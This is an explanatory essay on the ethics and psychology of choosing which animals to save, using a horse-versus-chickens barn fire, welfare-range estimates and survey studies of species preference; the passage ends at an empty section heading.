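# Counting lives and ranking species: how people choose between animals, and what machines should do

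## The choice between one horse and several chickens

People who can save only some of the animals in danger do not always save the larger number. Many would rescue one horse before several chickens. Philosophers disagree about whether any ranking of species can justify that choice. Psychologists have tried to measure how much more people value some species than others. Engineers now face the problem too, because a car's software or a language model can also give one kind of animal priority over another.

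A horse and five chickens are trapped in a burning barn, the horse in a stall and the chickens in a crate. A neighbour has time for one trip inside. She can lead out the horse or carry out the crate, and the fire will kill whatever she leaves behind.

Real barn fires rarely leave time for this much thought. According to *Barn fires involving farm animals*, guidance from the Ontario municipality of North Perth, an experienced person needs about a minute to halter a cooperative horse and lead it 100 feet, and flames normally engulf a barn within six minutes. The advice is to start with the animals closest to the doors, because they are the easiest to reach. In the imagined barn, the horse and the crate are equally near and equally quick to move, and the neighbour runs no risk, so the only difference is the animals themselves.

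### Why someone might save the horse

Suppose she leads out the horse. An onlooker cannot tell why, because at least four different reasons would support that choice.

She may think the horse has more to lose. A young horse can have twenty years ahead of it and a laying hen only a few, and perhaps a horse can also enjoy its life more intensely than a hen. This is a claim about welfare, and facts about the particular animals could prove it wrong. If the horse were old, lame and due to be put down in the morning, welfare would give her little reason to prefer it.

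Or she may think that horses have a higher moral status than chickens. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an individual as having moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. A horse has moral status if its suffering is a reason to help it even when nobody owns it or will miss it, whereas the only reason to save a saddle comes from the people who want to use it. If she ranks the horse above a hen in status, she thinks its interests count for more in themselves, so its claim to rescue would be stronger than a single hen's even if both would lose the same amount of good life by dying. Philosophers have sketched several ways in which status could come in degrees. For example, there might be strong reasons against killing a dog and only very weak ones against killing a fish, or a presumption against hurting a chicken and none against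 killing it. But the entry finds no fine-grained account of these degrees, because philosophers who accept them have concentrated on the gap between animals and beings with full moral status. There is therefore little worked-out theory to support ranking horses slightly above chickens.

Having more to lose is easy to confuse with having higher status, and the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns against inferring status from the strength of a reason to help. It may be worse for a father to kill his own child than a stranger's, though the two children have the same status. The philosophers Jeff McMahan and Peter Singer both hold that death is not very bad for most animals but very bad for an ordinary adult human. On their views, there would be far more reason to save a human than a rabbit even if the two had equal status, because the human benefits so much more from rescue.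 (McMahan thinks they are in fact unequal, on other grounds.) Likewise, a stronger reason to save the horse than a hen would not show that the horse has higher status.

The neighbour may instead be thinking of the owner. The horse cost a great deal and the owner loves it, while the chickens are cheap to replace. Fire advice for farmers from Oneida County, New York, ranks human safety first and property, "as a business investment", second. It also prepares farmers for a fire crew asking which building to save first. The owner's money and grief are real reasons to save the horse, but for the owner's sake. If the horse were a stray and the five hens were a child's pets, the same reasons would favour the hens.

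Finally, she may simply prefer horses, perhaps because she rode as a girl and finds hens unpleasant. That preference would explain her choice, but it wouldn't give anyone else a reason to choose the same way.

These grounds can also combine. *Are humans natural speciesists?* (Herzog, 2025) recounts Singer's argument that the deaths of about 3,000 people in the World Trade Center attack were a greater tragedy than the slaughter of millions of chickens on the same day. Singer gave two reasons: the victims' families and friends suffered from the loss, and death is worse for a being with a vivid sense of its own existence over time. Neither reason requires humans to have a higher status.

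Singer compares humans with animals, and most people already have an answer to that comparison before they consider any of these grounds. They give every human being, including infants, a special standing that they deny to most animals, so a choice between a person and a dog mostly reflects that standing. When the choice is between a horse and chickens, no human life is at stake, and any ranking has to come from beliefs about the animals, ties to them or taste. Comparing two animal species is therefore a better way to study those other influences.

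### Utilitarianism, deontology and speciesism

Utilitarianism is the view that "one ought always to promote overall well-being", in the wording of *Introduction to Utilitarianism*, the opening chapter of an online textbook. The view has four parts:

- Consequentialism: people should always act so as to bring about more value overall.
- Welfarism: nothing makes an outcome better or worse except how well the lives of those in it go.
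- Impartiality: the same amount of well-being counts for the same, whoever enjoys it.
- Aggregationism: to find how good an outcome is, add up the value of each life it contains.

A utilitarian in the barn would therefore estimate how much the horse and each of the five chickens would lose by dying, how much pain the fire would cause them, and how upset the owner would be. She would then save whichever side left the higher total well-being. Her own fondness for horses would count only through the pleasure or distress the outcome gave her. Species would matter only as a clue to how much well-being is at stake, and whether one horse outweighs five chickens would depend on her estimates.

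Impartiality of this sort rests on equal consideration of interests, the principle that equal interests count equally, whoever has them. People often misread this principle. It does not require identical treatment. *What Is Speciesism?* (Horta, 2010) describes two patients whose lives are in equal danger, one from liver disease and the other from heart disease. A doctor who considers them equally will treat them differently because they need different things. The principle also does not imply that all lives have equal value. If burning hurts a hen as much as it hurts a horse, the two pains count equally, but this does not settle whether the hen loses as much as the horse when it dies.

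Deontological theories judge choices by something other than their outcomes. In the most familiar versions, some acts are wrong however good their results, and a moral reason of this kind against killing or harming is called a constraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) gives the standard example of a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing one healthy patient for his organs. In an animal version, a vet could save five sick horses by killing a healthy one. Philosophers disagree about whether the constraint protects horses at all. According to the same encyclopedia's *The Moral Status of Animals*, the animal rights philosopher Tom Regan argued that many animals have inherent value and that people who use them as mere means violate their rights. On another view, constraints this strong protect only beings with full moral status, and choices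 about other beings should depend on what is best overall.

Deontologists also argue that people may sometimes do less good than they could. Many people think a parent may save her own child instead of two children she has no tie to. If something similar holds for animals, the horse's owner could be entitled to save it because it is hers, while the neighbour would not have that justification. But owning a horse is very different from being a child's parent, so extending the permission to animals needs its own argument.

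"Speciesism" is the most contested of these words. Richard Ryder coined it in the 1970s for a prejudice in favour of humans that he thought similar to racism, and Singer popularised it. People can also favour some animals over others in this way. Animal Ethics, an advocacy organisation, gives the example that people in many cultures treat dogs better than chickens. Horta's preferred definition includes such cases, because it covers any unjustified disadvantageous treatment or consideration of those who do not belong to "one or more particular species", whatever reason people give for it. He compares it with two narrower definitions. One excludes treatment that people defend by citing individuals' capacities, and the other includes only treatment "on the basis of species membership alone".

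Horta accepts that the argument for the narrowest definition is sound but rejects the definition on practical grounds. Racists have often claimed that their victims lack some ability or have a less developed culture, and nobody thinks this makes them any less racist. He sees no reason to judge speciesists more leniently. The same worry applies to the hens. Both chickens and horses recognise large numbers of individuals in their social hierarchies, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on animals notes, but a person who dislikes hens can always say that they are too unintelligent to matter.

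Still, the narrow sense of speciesism is more useful for the barn case. In this sense, speciesism means giving an individual more or less moral weight because of its species alone, whether or not this is justified. This definition distinguishes two neighbours whom the wide sense can group together. One would save the horse because it is a horse, and would still do so if she learned that hens enjoy their lives just as much. The other would save the horse because she believes it has more good life ahead of it, and would change her mind if she learned this was false. Only the first is a speciesist in the narrow sense, even if the second is wrong about the facts.

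If the five chickens were the last of their breed, some people would save them for their rarity. Horta points out that a species cannot suffer or enjoy anything, so concern for individuals gives no reason to value a rare lynx above a common cat. Anyone who wants to save the hens because they are rare needs a reason other than concern for individuals.

### Leaving an animal to die and killing it

The barn fire presents a rescue choice, in which two individuals or groups are in danger and the rescuer cannot save both. The fire, not the rescuer, kills the animals she leaves behind.

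In a second version of the case, the fire is burning towards the five chickens, and the horse is safe in the yard. The neighbour can save the chickens only by driving the horse into the burning doorway, where its body will block the flames. This is a sacrificial dilemma, a choice about whether to kill some individuals, who would otherwise live, to save more. The species and the number of deaths on each side are the same as before, but the neighbour's part in the horse's death has changed.

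Many deontologists think the difference between killing and failing to prevent a death matters a great deal. In their standard comparison, a man who holds a baby's head under water kills it, and a man who sees a baby face down in a puddle and walks on fails to prevent its death. Both may act terribly, but they break different duties. Many of the same philosophers accept, however, that a bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five workmen and onto one, since he only redirects an existing threat.

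Because of this, an answer to a sacrificial dilemma is poor evidence of how much someone values an animal. A person could save five chickens over one horse in the original barn and still refuse to drive the horse into the fire. These choices are consistent if she values the five chickens more but also accepts a constraint against killing, so her refusal doesn't show that she values the horse more.

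Willingness to kill is just as ambiguous. *Sidetracked by trolleys*, a paper on how psychologists use such dilemmas, argues that utilitarianism is at its core the impartial pursuit of everyone's good. Utilitarians reject rules against harm only as a consequence of that aim, and egoists reject those rules too. *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* similarly argues that a person may agree to sacrifice one for several just because harming others bothers him less. A farmer who would wring one hen's neck to save five others may care about the greatest good for hens, or he may have wrung so many necks that one more doesn't bother him.

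### What people choose, what they ought to choose, and what a machine should choose

The barn case raises three questions: what people would choose, what they ought to choose, and what someone should build a machine to choose. Evidence that settles one can leave the others open. Surveys and experiments can address the first, but the second calls for moral argument. The third is a design question that draws on both.

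Even if nine people in ten would save the horse, they could still be wrong. *Introduction to Utilitarianism* points out that people in Western societies once found it intuitively obvious that women and people of colour had fewer rights than white men, and that it was permissible to own slaves. It would be a lucky coincidence if the present generation were the first with no such mistakes. A defender of common opinion can reply that moral argument has to start from some judgments, and that a widely shared one deserves some weight. But how much it deserves depends on people's reasons. Their judgment deserves more weight if they would save the horse because it has more to lose, which is a claim others can check, than if they would save it because they find horses handsome, which is a matter of taste.

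Herzog asks whether a self-driving car should swerve to avoid an old man if it will run over a dog as a result. He describes the Moral Machine, an online game in which players decide whom a car with failed brakes should hit. The researchers behind the game were looking for widely accepted rules that could, in principle, help to tune self-driving cars. A designer who programs these rules into a car has to assume that the machine should do what the public would do. The public has to share the road with the car, which is a reason to follow its preferences, but the software would then repeat the public's mistakes in every car that runs it.

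Even a correct answer about what the neighbour ought to do might not apply to a machine. If an owner may save her own horse because it is hers, that permission doesn't extend to a rescue robot or a passing car, which owns no animals. A manufacturer could program the machine to favour its buyer's animals, but that would need a separate defence. The neighbour also decides once, about animals she can see and may know, while a designer writes one rule for thousands of encounters with animals that nobody has assessed and has to consider how often the rule will give the wrong result.

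Designers may therefore have good reason to choose a rule cruder than the moral view behind it. Philosophers have considered a similar argument about people. Someone who believes that only beings with certain mental capacities have full moral status might still want everyone to treat all humans as having it, because a simple and stable criterion is harder to misapply. A car's software might likewise sort animals by size or species, since it can distinguish a horse from a hen on camera but cannot estimate how many good years either has left. Designers would need to defend such a rule by its effects on the road, and it would not show that a horse is worth more than a hen.

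## What utilitarianism counts equally

Utilitarians give equal weight to equal amounts of welfare. People often mistake this for the view that every life counts the same, which would mean saving the five chickens in the barn because five is more than one. Utilitarians accept that kind of head count only in special cases, since a hen's death may take away much less welfare than a horse's, or more.

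The mistake is easy to make. Caviola and Greene's *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism* illustrates the duty to do the most good with a choice between saving one life and saving two, where a utilitarian has to save two. That is correct when the lives are alike, since two similar people lose about twice as much by dying as one does, but a horse and a hen do not lose similar amounts.

### Equal interests in Bentham and Singer

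The old slogan "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one" probably encourages the head count too. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill credited it to Jeremy Bentham, the founder of English utilitarianism, and explained in the same passage that one person's happiness counts for as much as another's if the two are equal in degree. So the slogan is about amounts of happiness and gives no reason to treat two deaths as equal losses.

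Bentham applied the idea to animals in a footnote to *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He observed that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby, so the power of reason cannot be what earns the baby protection. For him, the right question was "Can they suffer?" People often quote that line but rarely mention that, a few sentences earlier, Bentham accepted killing animals for food. He argued that they do not dread death in advance, that a slaughterer can kill them faster than nature would, and that a quick death does them no harm. He did object to tormenting them.

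Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) uses the example of slapping a horse and slapping a baby. A hard slap on the rump barely hurts a horse, but the same slap would hurt a baby a good deal, so it is worse to slap the baby. A heavier blow, perhaps with a stick, would hurt the horse as much as the slap hurts the baby. Singer holds that this blow is just as bad as the slap if there is no good reason for either. He is comparing amounts of pain, and species matters only because a horse's thicker skin makes the same slap hurt less.

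Singer treated killing as a separate question, and he did not think it speciesist to hold that death is worse for a being who can plan for the future.

Pain and death differ because a pain is itself an amount of negative welfare, so two pains of equal intensity and duration are equal amounts. A death prevents whatever welfare would have come after it, which can be a lot, a little or a negative amount.

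### The barn in numbers

On the simplest account, the loss from a death is the number of years the animal would still have lived, multiplied by its average welfare per year. To take invented figures, suppose the horse has 15 years left and each of the five chickens has 4. Suppose also that a year of the horse's life counts as one unit of welfare and a year of a chicken's life as half a unit.

| What the rescuer adds up | Horse | Five chickens | Larger side |
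|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | 1 | 5 | Chickens |
| Years of life left | 15 | 20 | Chickens |
| Welfare in those years | 15 | 10 | Horse |

The rescuer saves the chickens if she counts lives or years, and the horse if she counts welfare. Only the third row, welfare, is the utilitarian sum. The five chickens have 20 years between them and the horse's total is 15, so the two sides are equal when a chicken-year is worth 0.75. A utilitarian saves the chickens if it is worth more than that, and the horse if it is worth less.

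The same sum gives an exchange rate. If a chicken-year is worth half a horse-year, each chicken would lose 2 units, so seven chickens count for slightly less than the horse and eight for slightly more. The rate applies only to these particular animals. If the horse had 9 years left instead of 15, five chickens would outweigh it, with a chicken-year still worth half a horse-year. And if the hens were going back to cages where their lives would contain more misery than pleasure, each remaining year would have negative value. A utilitarian would then not count death as a loss to the hens, though she would still want to spare them the suffering of the fire.

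Utilitarians also have to count the pain of burning, separately from the years of life lost. If each animal would suffer for the same length of time, the five chickens would suffer more in total than the horse as long as each chicken felt more than one fifth as much pain as the horse. If a chicken feels half as much, the totals are 2.5 for the chickens and 1 for the horse. Counting pain can therefore favour saving the chickens while counting years of life favours saving the horse. A complete answer has to weigh a few minutes of extreme pain against years of ordinary contentment, and utilitarians disagree about how to do that even for one person.

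### Estimating how much an animal can feel

The uncertain number here is the value of a chicken-year. A public survey would not supply it, because it would measure what people think of hens rather than what hens feel. The most thorough attempt to estimate it from evidence about the animals is the Moral Weight Project of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and donors. The philosopher Bob Fischer led the project from 2021 to 2023, and its results appear in *Weighing Animal Welfare* (Oxford University Press, 2024), which he edited.

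The project estimates animals' welfare ranges as shares of the human range. A welfare range is the distance between the best and the worst that an animal of a given kind can feel at a time. For the human "best", the project uses the ordinary welfare of a person in full health, rather than ecstasy. The team assumed hedonism, the theory that welfare consists entirely of pleasant and unpleasant experience. They also assumed that equal amounts of welfare count equally, which excludes views such as Shelly Kagan's, on which an animal's status also affects how much its welfare matters.

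A range of 0.5 means that an animal's best and worst experiences are half as intense as a human's. Two such animals are not necessarily worth one person, because capacity for welfare also depends on lifespan. Rethink Priorities gives the example of an animal with a range of 0.5 that lives 10 years. A human who lives 80 years has twice the range for eight times as long, and so sixteen times the capacity for welfare.

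The project's purpose was to compare ways of spending money. Fischer (2024), in *How to Express Improvements in Animal Welfare in DALYs-averted*, addresses donors who want to do the most good per dollar and so need a common unit for helping people and helping animals. He uses the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which is one lost year of healthy human life. Suppose human welfare runs from −50 to 50 and chicken welfare from −5 to 5. A hen in a conventional cage is at −2.5, halfway down the negative part of her range, and moving her to a cage-free barn raises her to −1.25. The gain of 1.25 is one fortieth of the 50 points between a neutral human life and a healthy one, so each year in the barn is worth 0.025 DALYs. These inputs are also invented, but the project uses the same steps.

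Nobody can directly measure how intense a hen's pleasure is, so the researchers began with theories of what pleasure and pain are for. Feelings may tell an animal how urgent something is, let it compare unlike options, or help it learn. Each theory suggests traits that might go with stronger feelings, and the researchers searched the scientific literature on 11 farmed species for about a hundred of these traits, which they call proxies. The proxies include parental care, a concept of oneself, and reversal learning, which is the ability to stop doing what used to bring a reward and switch to something else. For each species, they judged whether each trait was probably present, probably absent, or unknown.

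Turning these judgments into a number requires a model, and several are defensible. One can add up the proxies, give more weight to those closest to pleasure and pain, or count neurons. The team gave each model a share of the final answer, then adjusted for the chance that some species experience more moments per second than humans do and the chance that the animal feels nothing. Duffy explains in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, the project's technical report, that the team ran simulations because a single figure, such as 0.45 for pigs, doesn't show how far off it might be.

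These estimates might be very far off. In Rethink Priorities' online table, the middle estimate for chickens is 0.332 and the 90 per cent interval runs from 0.002 to 0.869, so the top is more than 400 times the bottom. For pigs, the middle estimate is 0.515 and the interval runs from 0.005 to 1.031. Much of this width comes from differences between models. A pig has about 0.5 per cent as many neurons as a human, which matches the bottom of its interval. Without the neuron-count model, the bottom would rise to 0.20.

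The book kept the basic method but changed the numbers. Grilo's *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants* (2025) compares the two versions and puts the book's average estimates at 0.40 for chickens and 0.44 for pigs. The estimate for carp rose from 0.089 online to 0.24 in the book. In a 2025 reply to Grilo, Fischer wrote that his team now stands behind only what the book contains. Grilo distrusts both sets of estimates because an animal can score fairly high on a list of behaviours however simple its nervous system is. He instead uses the geometric mean of the online estimate and the animal's neuron count as a fraction of a human's, which lowers the estimates to 0.029 for chickens and 0.051 for pigs.

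Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, objects to the scoring. The reviewers marked traits as present or absent, so shrimp and bonobos both count as social although bonobos have much richer social lives. Some species may also score low only because nobody has studied them. And a list of 5,000 proxies instead of 48 would probably widen the gaps, since clever animals have many narrow skills that simple animals lack. Fischer agreed with all of this in his reply and called the models "toy models". He added that the errors run in both directions, since correcting for the lack of research would raise the figures for fish and flies, while grading traits by degree would lower some others. He also said the project was based on the idea that researchers should not assume differences between species that they cannot justify. Someone who starts by expecting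 large differences will find the results much less persuasive.

The 11 species don't include the horse, but the pig, the only mammal on the list, can serve as a rough substitute. If the chicken and the horse live equally far up their own ranges, the value of a chicken-year in horse-years is roughly the chicken's range divided by the pig's.

| Source of the figures | Chicken | Pig | Chicken ÷ pig | Saved in the barn |
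|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, online table | 0.332 | 0.515 | 0.64 | Horse |
| *Weighing Animal Welfare* | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.91 | Chickens |
| Grilo's own figures | 0.029 | 0.051 | 0.57 | Horse |
| Neurons alone | 0.0026 | 0.0050 | 0.51 | Horse |

Estimates for chickens differ by a factor of more than 100, but the ratio of chicken to pig always falls between one half and one. A method that gives chickens a low value relative to humans tends to give pigs a low value too, so comparisons between two animals depend less on the method than comparisons between either animal and a person. The barn case remains unsettled because the break-even value of 0.75 lies within that range, and switching from the online table to the book is enough to reverse the answer. Horses have much bigger brains than pigs, so the true figure for horses might be higher.

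Fischer has long told people to trust only the order of magnitude of his estimates, which makes them too imprecise to settle the choice between five chickens and one horse. But 100 chickens would have 400 years between them, so the horse would win only if a chicken-year were worth less than 0.0375 of a horse-year, which is far below every ratio in the table.

Tatjana Višak argues for treating the ranges as equal in *Capacity for Welfare Across Species* (2022), and a chapter of Fischer's book replies to her. Faria (2024), in a review of Višak's book, points out that people already rely on some answer to the question of whether the ranges are equal whenever they kill animals for food or leave them behind in floods and wildfires. One way to reach equality is to measure each animal against what is possible for its own kind, so that a hen and a horse are equally well off if each has everything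 its kind can want. A chicken-year would then equal a horse-year, and the chickens would come out ahead by 20 to 15. The weakness of this view is that it could make an animal with a single dim pleasure as well off as one with a rich emotional life, provided each had all it was capable of.

Even with exact welfare ranges, the rescuer would still need to know how far up its range each animal lives. If hens have 0.6 of a horse's range, but these hens live at 80 per cent of their best while the horse, lame and alone, lives at 40 per cent of his, a year of a hen's life is worth more than a year of the horse's (0.48 against 0.40). The usual tools for assessing farm animals do not measure this. They sort farms into grades such as "excellent", "enhanced" and "acceptable", and Fischer notes in a 2025 article that their designers deliberately leave open how much better one grade is than the next. The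 grades are good enough for deciding when a farmer must step in, but they cannot be multiplied by years to compare the value of animals' lives.

### Animals that someone will replace

So far the sum has counted the years an animal would have lived as lost when it dies, but on a working farm a new animal may replace it. Suppose the farmer always keeps five hens. If the fire kills these five, he orders five chicks, which the hatchery breeds only because he ordered them. The farm will have five hens in every future year whether or not the neighbour carries out the crate. If the new hens live as well as the old ones would have, the fire causes no lasting loss of chicken welfare. If nobody will replace the horse, its 15 years are lost, so saving the horse does more good however good a hen's life may be.

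This is the replaceability argument. Singer discusses it in *Practical Ethics* (1979), taking it from defenders of meat-eating such as Leslie Stephen, who wrote that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig. It follows from what Singer calls the total view, on which adding a happy being to the world is as good as adding the same amount of happiness to beings already in it. Singer had rejected the argument in *Animal Liberation*, but in *Practical Ethics* he accepted it for animals with no sense of themselves as existing over time, provided their lives are pleasant, their deaths are painless and they are actually replaced.

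Those conditions narrow the argument considerably. It doesn't excuse killing hens whose lives are miserable, and new chicks don't make up for the pain of burning to death. But the basic worry remains that the argument treats animals as containers for welfare. Tom Regan compared this to valuing what is in a cup but not the cup itself. On a purely hedonistic version of the total view, the argument even seems to apply to people, if someone could replace them secretly and without causing grief.

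Singer avoided the conclusion that people are replaceable by counting their preferences. Death frustrates a person's desire to finish a book or see her children grow up, and creating another person with other desires does not satisfy hers. This argument protects a horse or a hen only if it also has desires about its own future.

Other utilitarians reject the total view and count only the welfare of beings that already exist or will exist whatever the rescuer does. The replacement chicks exist only if the present hens die, so on this "prior existence" view their happiness cannot make up for the hens' deaths, and the 20 chicken-years go back into the sum. Višak defends a position of this kind in *Killing Happy Animals* (2013). But if the happiness of a possible animal gives no reason to create it, its suffering seems to give no reason against creating it either, and hardly anyone believes that.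 A utilitarian who wants to keep the barn sum as it stands has to answer this problem. On the total view, the sum depends on whether the farmer plans to buy more hens.

### Death without plans

The sum also assumes that dying is bad for a hen, which Bentham denied. The usual defence is the deprivation account, which Thomas Nagel set out in his essay "Death" (1970). On this account, death is bad for someone if it deprives her of good life she would otherwise have had, even though being dead is not unpleasant. The harm to a hen is then the loss of four years of dust-bathing, sunshine and food.

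The opposing view is based on desire. Bernard Williams argued in the 1970s that people are kept going by "categorical" desires, which do not depend on their being alive anyway, such as the wish to raise a child or complete a piece of work. Ruth Cigman applied the idea to animals in 1981 and concluded that death is no misfortune for a creature without such desires. For example, a hen wants grain when she is hungry, but she does not want to stay alive so that she can eat grain later.

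If that is right, and horses have no such desires either, then neither horses nor chickens lose anything by dying. Only the pain of the fire counts, and the break-even value drops from 0.75 to 0.2. On every ratio in the table above, the neighbour should carry out the chickens. This is odd, because people who doubt that death can harm animals usually expect the doubt to count against hens in particular.

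But there is good reason to think an animal can lose something it has never thought about. A vet who vaccinates a foal hurts it now to protect it from an illness next year. The foal has no view about next year, yet most people would agree the injection is for its own good. That makes sense only if the foal's future welfare already matters for its sake. And if a healthy year would benefit the foal, missing that year by dying seems to harm it. Human babies have no plans either, and few people conclude that death does them no harm.

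McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) takes a position between these two. On his account, an animal's loss depends on how much reason it has now to care about its later life. That reason is weaker, and the loss smaller, when memory, desire and character connect the animal less closely to its later self. Suppose, again with invented figures, that in the barn this connection is 0.8 for the horse and 0.4 for each hen, and that their years are equally good. The horse then loses 12 units (15 × 0.8) and the hens lose 8 between them (20 × 0.4), so the horse's death is the greater loss even though hens enjoy life as much as horses do. A person could therefore accept Višak's claim that welfare ranges are equal and still save the horse. She would need evidence that hens' lives are less connected over time, and nobody has a measure of connection even as good as the rough proxies for welfare ranges.

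### Whether enough hens must outweigh a horse

If a chicken-year has any value above zero, some number of chickens will outweigh the horse. If it is worth one hundredth of a horse-year, the number is 376. The same reasoning applies to shrimp and insects, with larger numbers, and many people think it goes wrong well before it reaches insects. Roger Crisp's story of Haydn and the oyster, in his 1997 book on Mill, raises the same problem within a single life. A soul waiting to be born may have either Haydn's 77 years of success and music or the life of an oyster, which contains only a faint, steady pleasure but can last as long as the soul likes. If welfare simply adds up, a long enough oyster life is the better choice, but most people would still choose to be Haydn.

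Grilo applies the assumptions behind the online welfare ranges to bacteria. He guesses that bacteria have just under a 0.5 per cent chance of being sentient, and multiplies by the roughly 10³⁰ bacteria on Earth. By this calculation, their possible welfare is more than four million billion times that of all humans. He thinks the ranges are too high, but he still expects effects on microorganisms to far outweigh effects on people. Fischer replied that his models are not meant for organisms whose chance of sentience is extremely low, but admitted that he could not say exactly where that limit lies. Chickens are well within the limit, since Rethink Priorities sees no good argument for putting their chance of sentience below 30 per cent.

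One response is to give horses strict priority, so that no number of hens can ever outweigh one horse. But rescuers rarely know that they will succeed, and strict priority has the strange result that a one-in-a-million chance of saving the horse would come before the certain rescue of a thousand hens. It is also hard to say where strict priority should begin. A row of animals could run from the horse down to the hen, each with slightly less to lose than the one before. It would be hard to deny that enough animals of any one kind in the row outweigh a single animal of the kind just before it. But if that is true at every step, enough hens outweigh the horse.

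Utilitarians can also question the intuition itself. Caviola and Greene report that people's feelings do not scale with numbers, so saving 1,000 lives feels about as good as saving 10. Someone trying to imagine a million hens probably pictures a large barn and reacts to that. This weakens the intuition about hens more than the one about Haydn, because the offer of the oyster's life involves only one subject living for a very long time, which people may feel they understand.

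Alex Voorhoeve offers a compromise in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). He would add up smaller claims against a larger one only if each is large enough, compared with the larger one, to be relevant. On this view, a million mild headaches never outweigh a life, but enough lost legs might. A hen in the barn stands to lose far more than someone with a headache, but her loss may still be small compared with the horse's. If a chicken-year is worth half a horse-year, each hen loses 2 units and the horse loses 15, so a hen's loss is a little over an eighth of the horse's. If a loss had to be at least a fifth of the horse's to be relevant, the neighbour should save the horse, however many hens there were. If the threshold were a tenth, she should save the hens once there were eight of them. Utilitarians reject such thresholds because a slight increase in the value of a hen's loss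 can take it from counting for nothing to counting in full.

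## How many animals people would trade for one

In a fire, few people would decide whom to save by multiplying years of life by welfare. Researchers have used two methods to study how people do weigh species. They describe an emergency and ask whom to save, or they ask directly for an exchange rate, the number of animals of one kind that are worth one individual of another. Nearly all of this research compares animals with humans, so an exchange rate between two other species, such as chickens and cows, usually has to be derived by comparing each with a person.

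### People and animals in danger

Petrinovich, O'Neill and Jorgensen (1993), in *An empirical study of moral intuitions*, gave university students a questionnaire built on two dilemmas. They varied who was in danger and how many, then worked out which features most affected the answers. The strongest influences included whether the victims were human or animal, whether they were Nazis, and whether they were relatives. The number of lives mattered less, and the rarity of a species mattered only slightly. One version, which Herzog describes, set a single man against the last five mountain gorillas on Earth. Both numbers and rarity favour saving the gorillas, but Petrinovich and his colleagues concluded that valuing human life above animal life was the most powerful principle they found.

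In *A preliminary cross-cultural study of moral intuitions*, O'Neill (1998) put such dilemmas to students at National Taiwan University, over half of whom belonged to an Eastern religion, and found that the features that had mattered to American students mattered to them too. She takes this as support for an evolved human nature. But university students in the two countries may share much of their upbringing, so their agreement is only modest evidence for that.

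People answer differently when the animal is their own. Topolski, Weaver and colleagues (2013), in *Choosing between the Emotional Dog and the Rational Pal*, asked 573 people to imagine a bus about to hit a pet and a person, with time to save only one. The person was in turn a foreign tourist, a stranger from the same town, a distant cousin, a best friend, a grandparent and a sibling. Respondents answered for each person twice, once with their own pet in danger and once with someone else's. Forty per cent said they would save their own pet over the tourist, but 13 per cent said they would save someone else's.

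Both versions involve the same tourist and, for most respondents, probably the same kind of animal. Valuing dogs or cats in general would count equally for both pets, so it cannot explain the gap. People's explanations fit this reading. Of those who chose their pet over the tourist, 60 per cent mentioned their bond with it, and another 27 per cent blamed the circumstances or blamed the tourist for not being smart enough to get out of the way. Fewer than 2 per cent said that an animal's life was as important as a human's.

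People were less willing to save their pet when the person in danger was closer to them. Among women, 45 per cent would save their pet rather than a tourist, 27 per cent rather than a distant cousin and 12 per cent rather than a best friend. The figures for men were 30, 15 and 3.5 per cent. Only 2 to 4 per cent of people, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses, would save a pet rather than a grandparent or sibling. The overall figure of 40 per cent for the tourist may well be too high for the general public, because the researchers recruited partly through a website for pet owners and 92 per cent of their respondents had owned a pet.

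People can also choose to save an animal for reasons that have little to do with how much they value it. Topolski and colleagues describe a small study by Cohen (2002) in which 16 people from a New York veterinary clinic said whom they would rescue first from a capsized boat. Seven chose their pet and five chose their partner. Ten explained that they would save whichever was least able to save itself. Someone who rescued the dog for that reason could still think their partner's life was worth far more.

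### Dogs and pigs in sinking boats

None of these studies varied the number of animals enough to yield an exchange rate. *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (Wilks, 2021) came closer. In it, 207 children aged five to nine and 222 American adults chose which of two sinking boats to save, or said they couldn't decide. The passengers could not swim. One boat held one human and the other held 1, 2, 10 or 100 dogs. Other questions put one dog in one boat and 2, 10 or 100 humans in the other, and a parallel set used pigs instead of dogs.

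Most adults saved the human: 85 per cent did so when the alternative was one dog, with 8 per cent saving the dog, and 61 per cent did so when it was a hundred dogs. According to the paper's abstract, "almost all" adults chose the human over 100 dogs or pigs, which overstates the result for dogs. Children were nearly evenly divided between one human and one dog, with 35 per cent saving the human, 28 per cent saving the dog and the rest unable to decide. But 71 per cent of children saved the dogs when there were a hundred.

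Both children and adults favoured pigs less than dogs. When the choice was between one human and one pig, 57 per cent of children saved the human and 18 per cent the pig, while 93 per cent of adults saved the human and 3 per cent the pig. The researchers chose pigs because they resemble dogs in size, behaviour and intelligence, but people class them as food.

To compare the two animals across all the questions, the researchers gave each person a score for how strongly they favoured humans. Zero meant they treated the two equally, and 14.96 meant they always put the human first. Choices involving larger numbers earned more points, but in proportion to the logarithm of the number, so that the hundred-to-one questions would not dominate the score.

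| Average preference for humans (maximum 14.96) | Over dogs | Over pigs |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 0.24 | 4.58 |
| Adults | 9.89 | 12.3 |

The children's score against dogs was so close to zero that chance could account for it. The gap between dogs and pigs was wider for children than for adults, but adults scored near the maximum against both animals, which left little room for a difference to show.

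To check whether the children simply liked dogs, a second study asked 61 children and 64 adults what "Mr. X", who always does the right thing, would do. The pattern was similar. The researchers had also included questions with a person against ten plates and a person against ten worms, to identify children who just picked the fuller boat. The results held without the children who seemed to be choosing by number.

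Other research suggests that this difference between children and adults is real. In a study by McGuire and colleagues that Herzog summarises, people aged 18 to 21 thought about animals much as older adults do, unlike children aged 9 to 11. *Children Value The Lives Of Animals More Than Adults Do*, an article on the advocacy site Plant Based News, describes another experiment, with dogs and chimpanzees. *Becoming Speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) extends the work to Spain, comparing humans with monkeys and varying the mental capacity of each to test whether children care less than adults about species or about intelligence.

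### One animal against several of another kind

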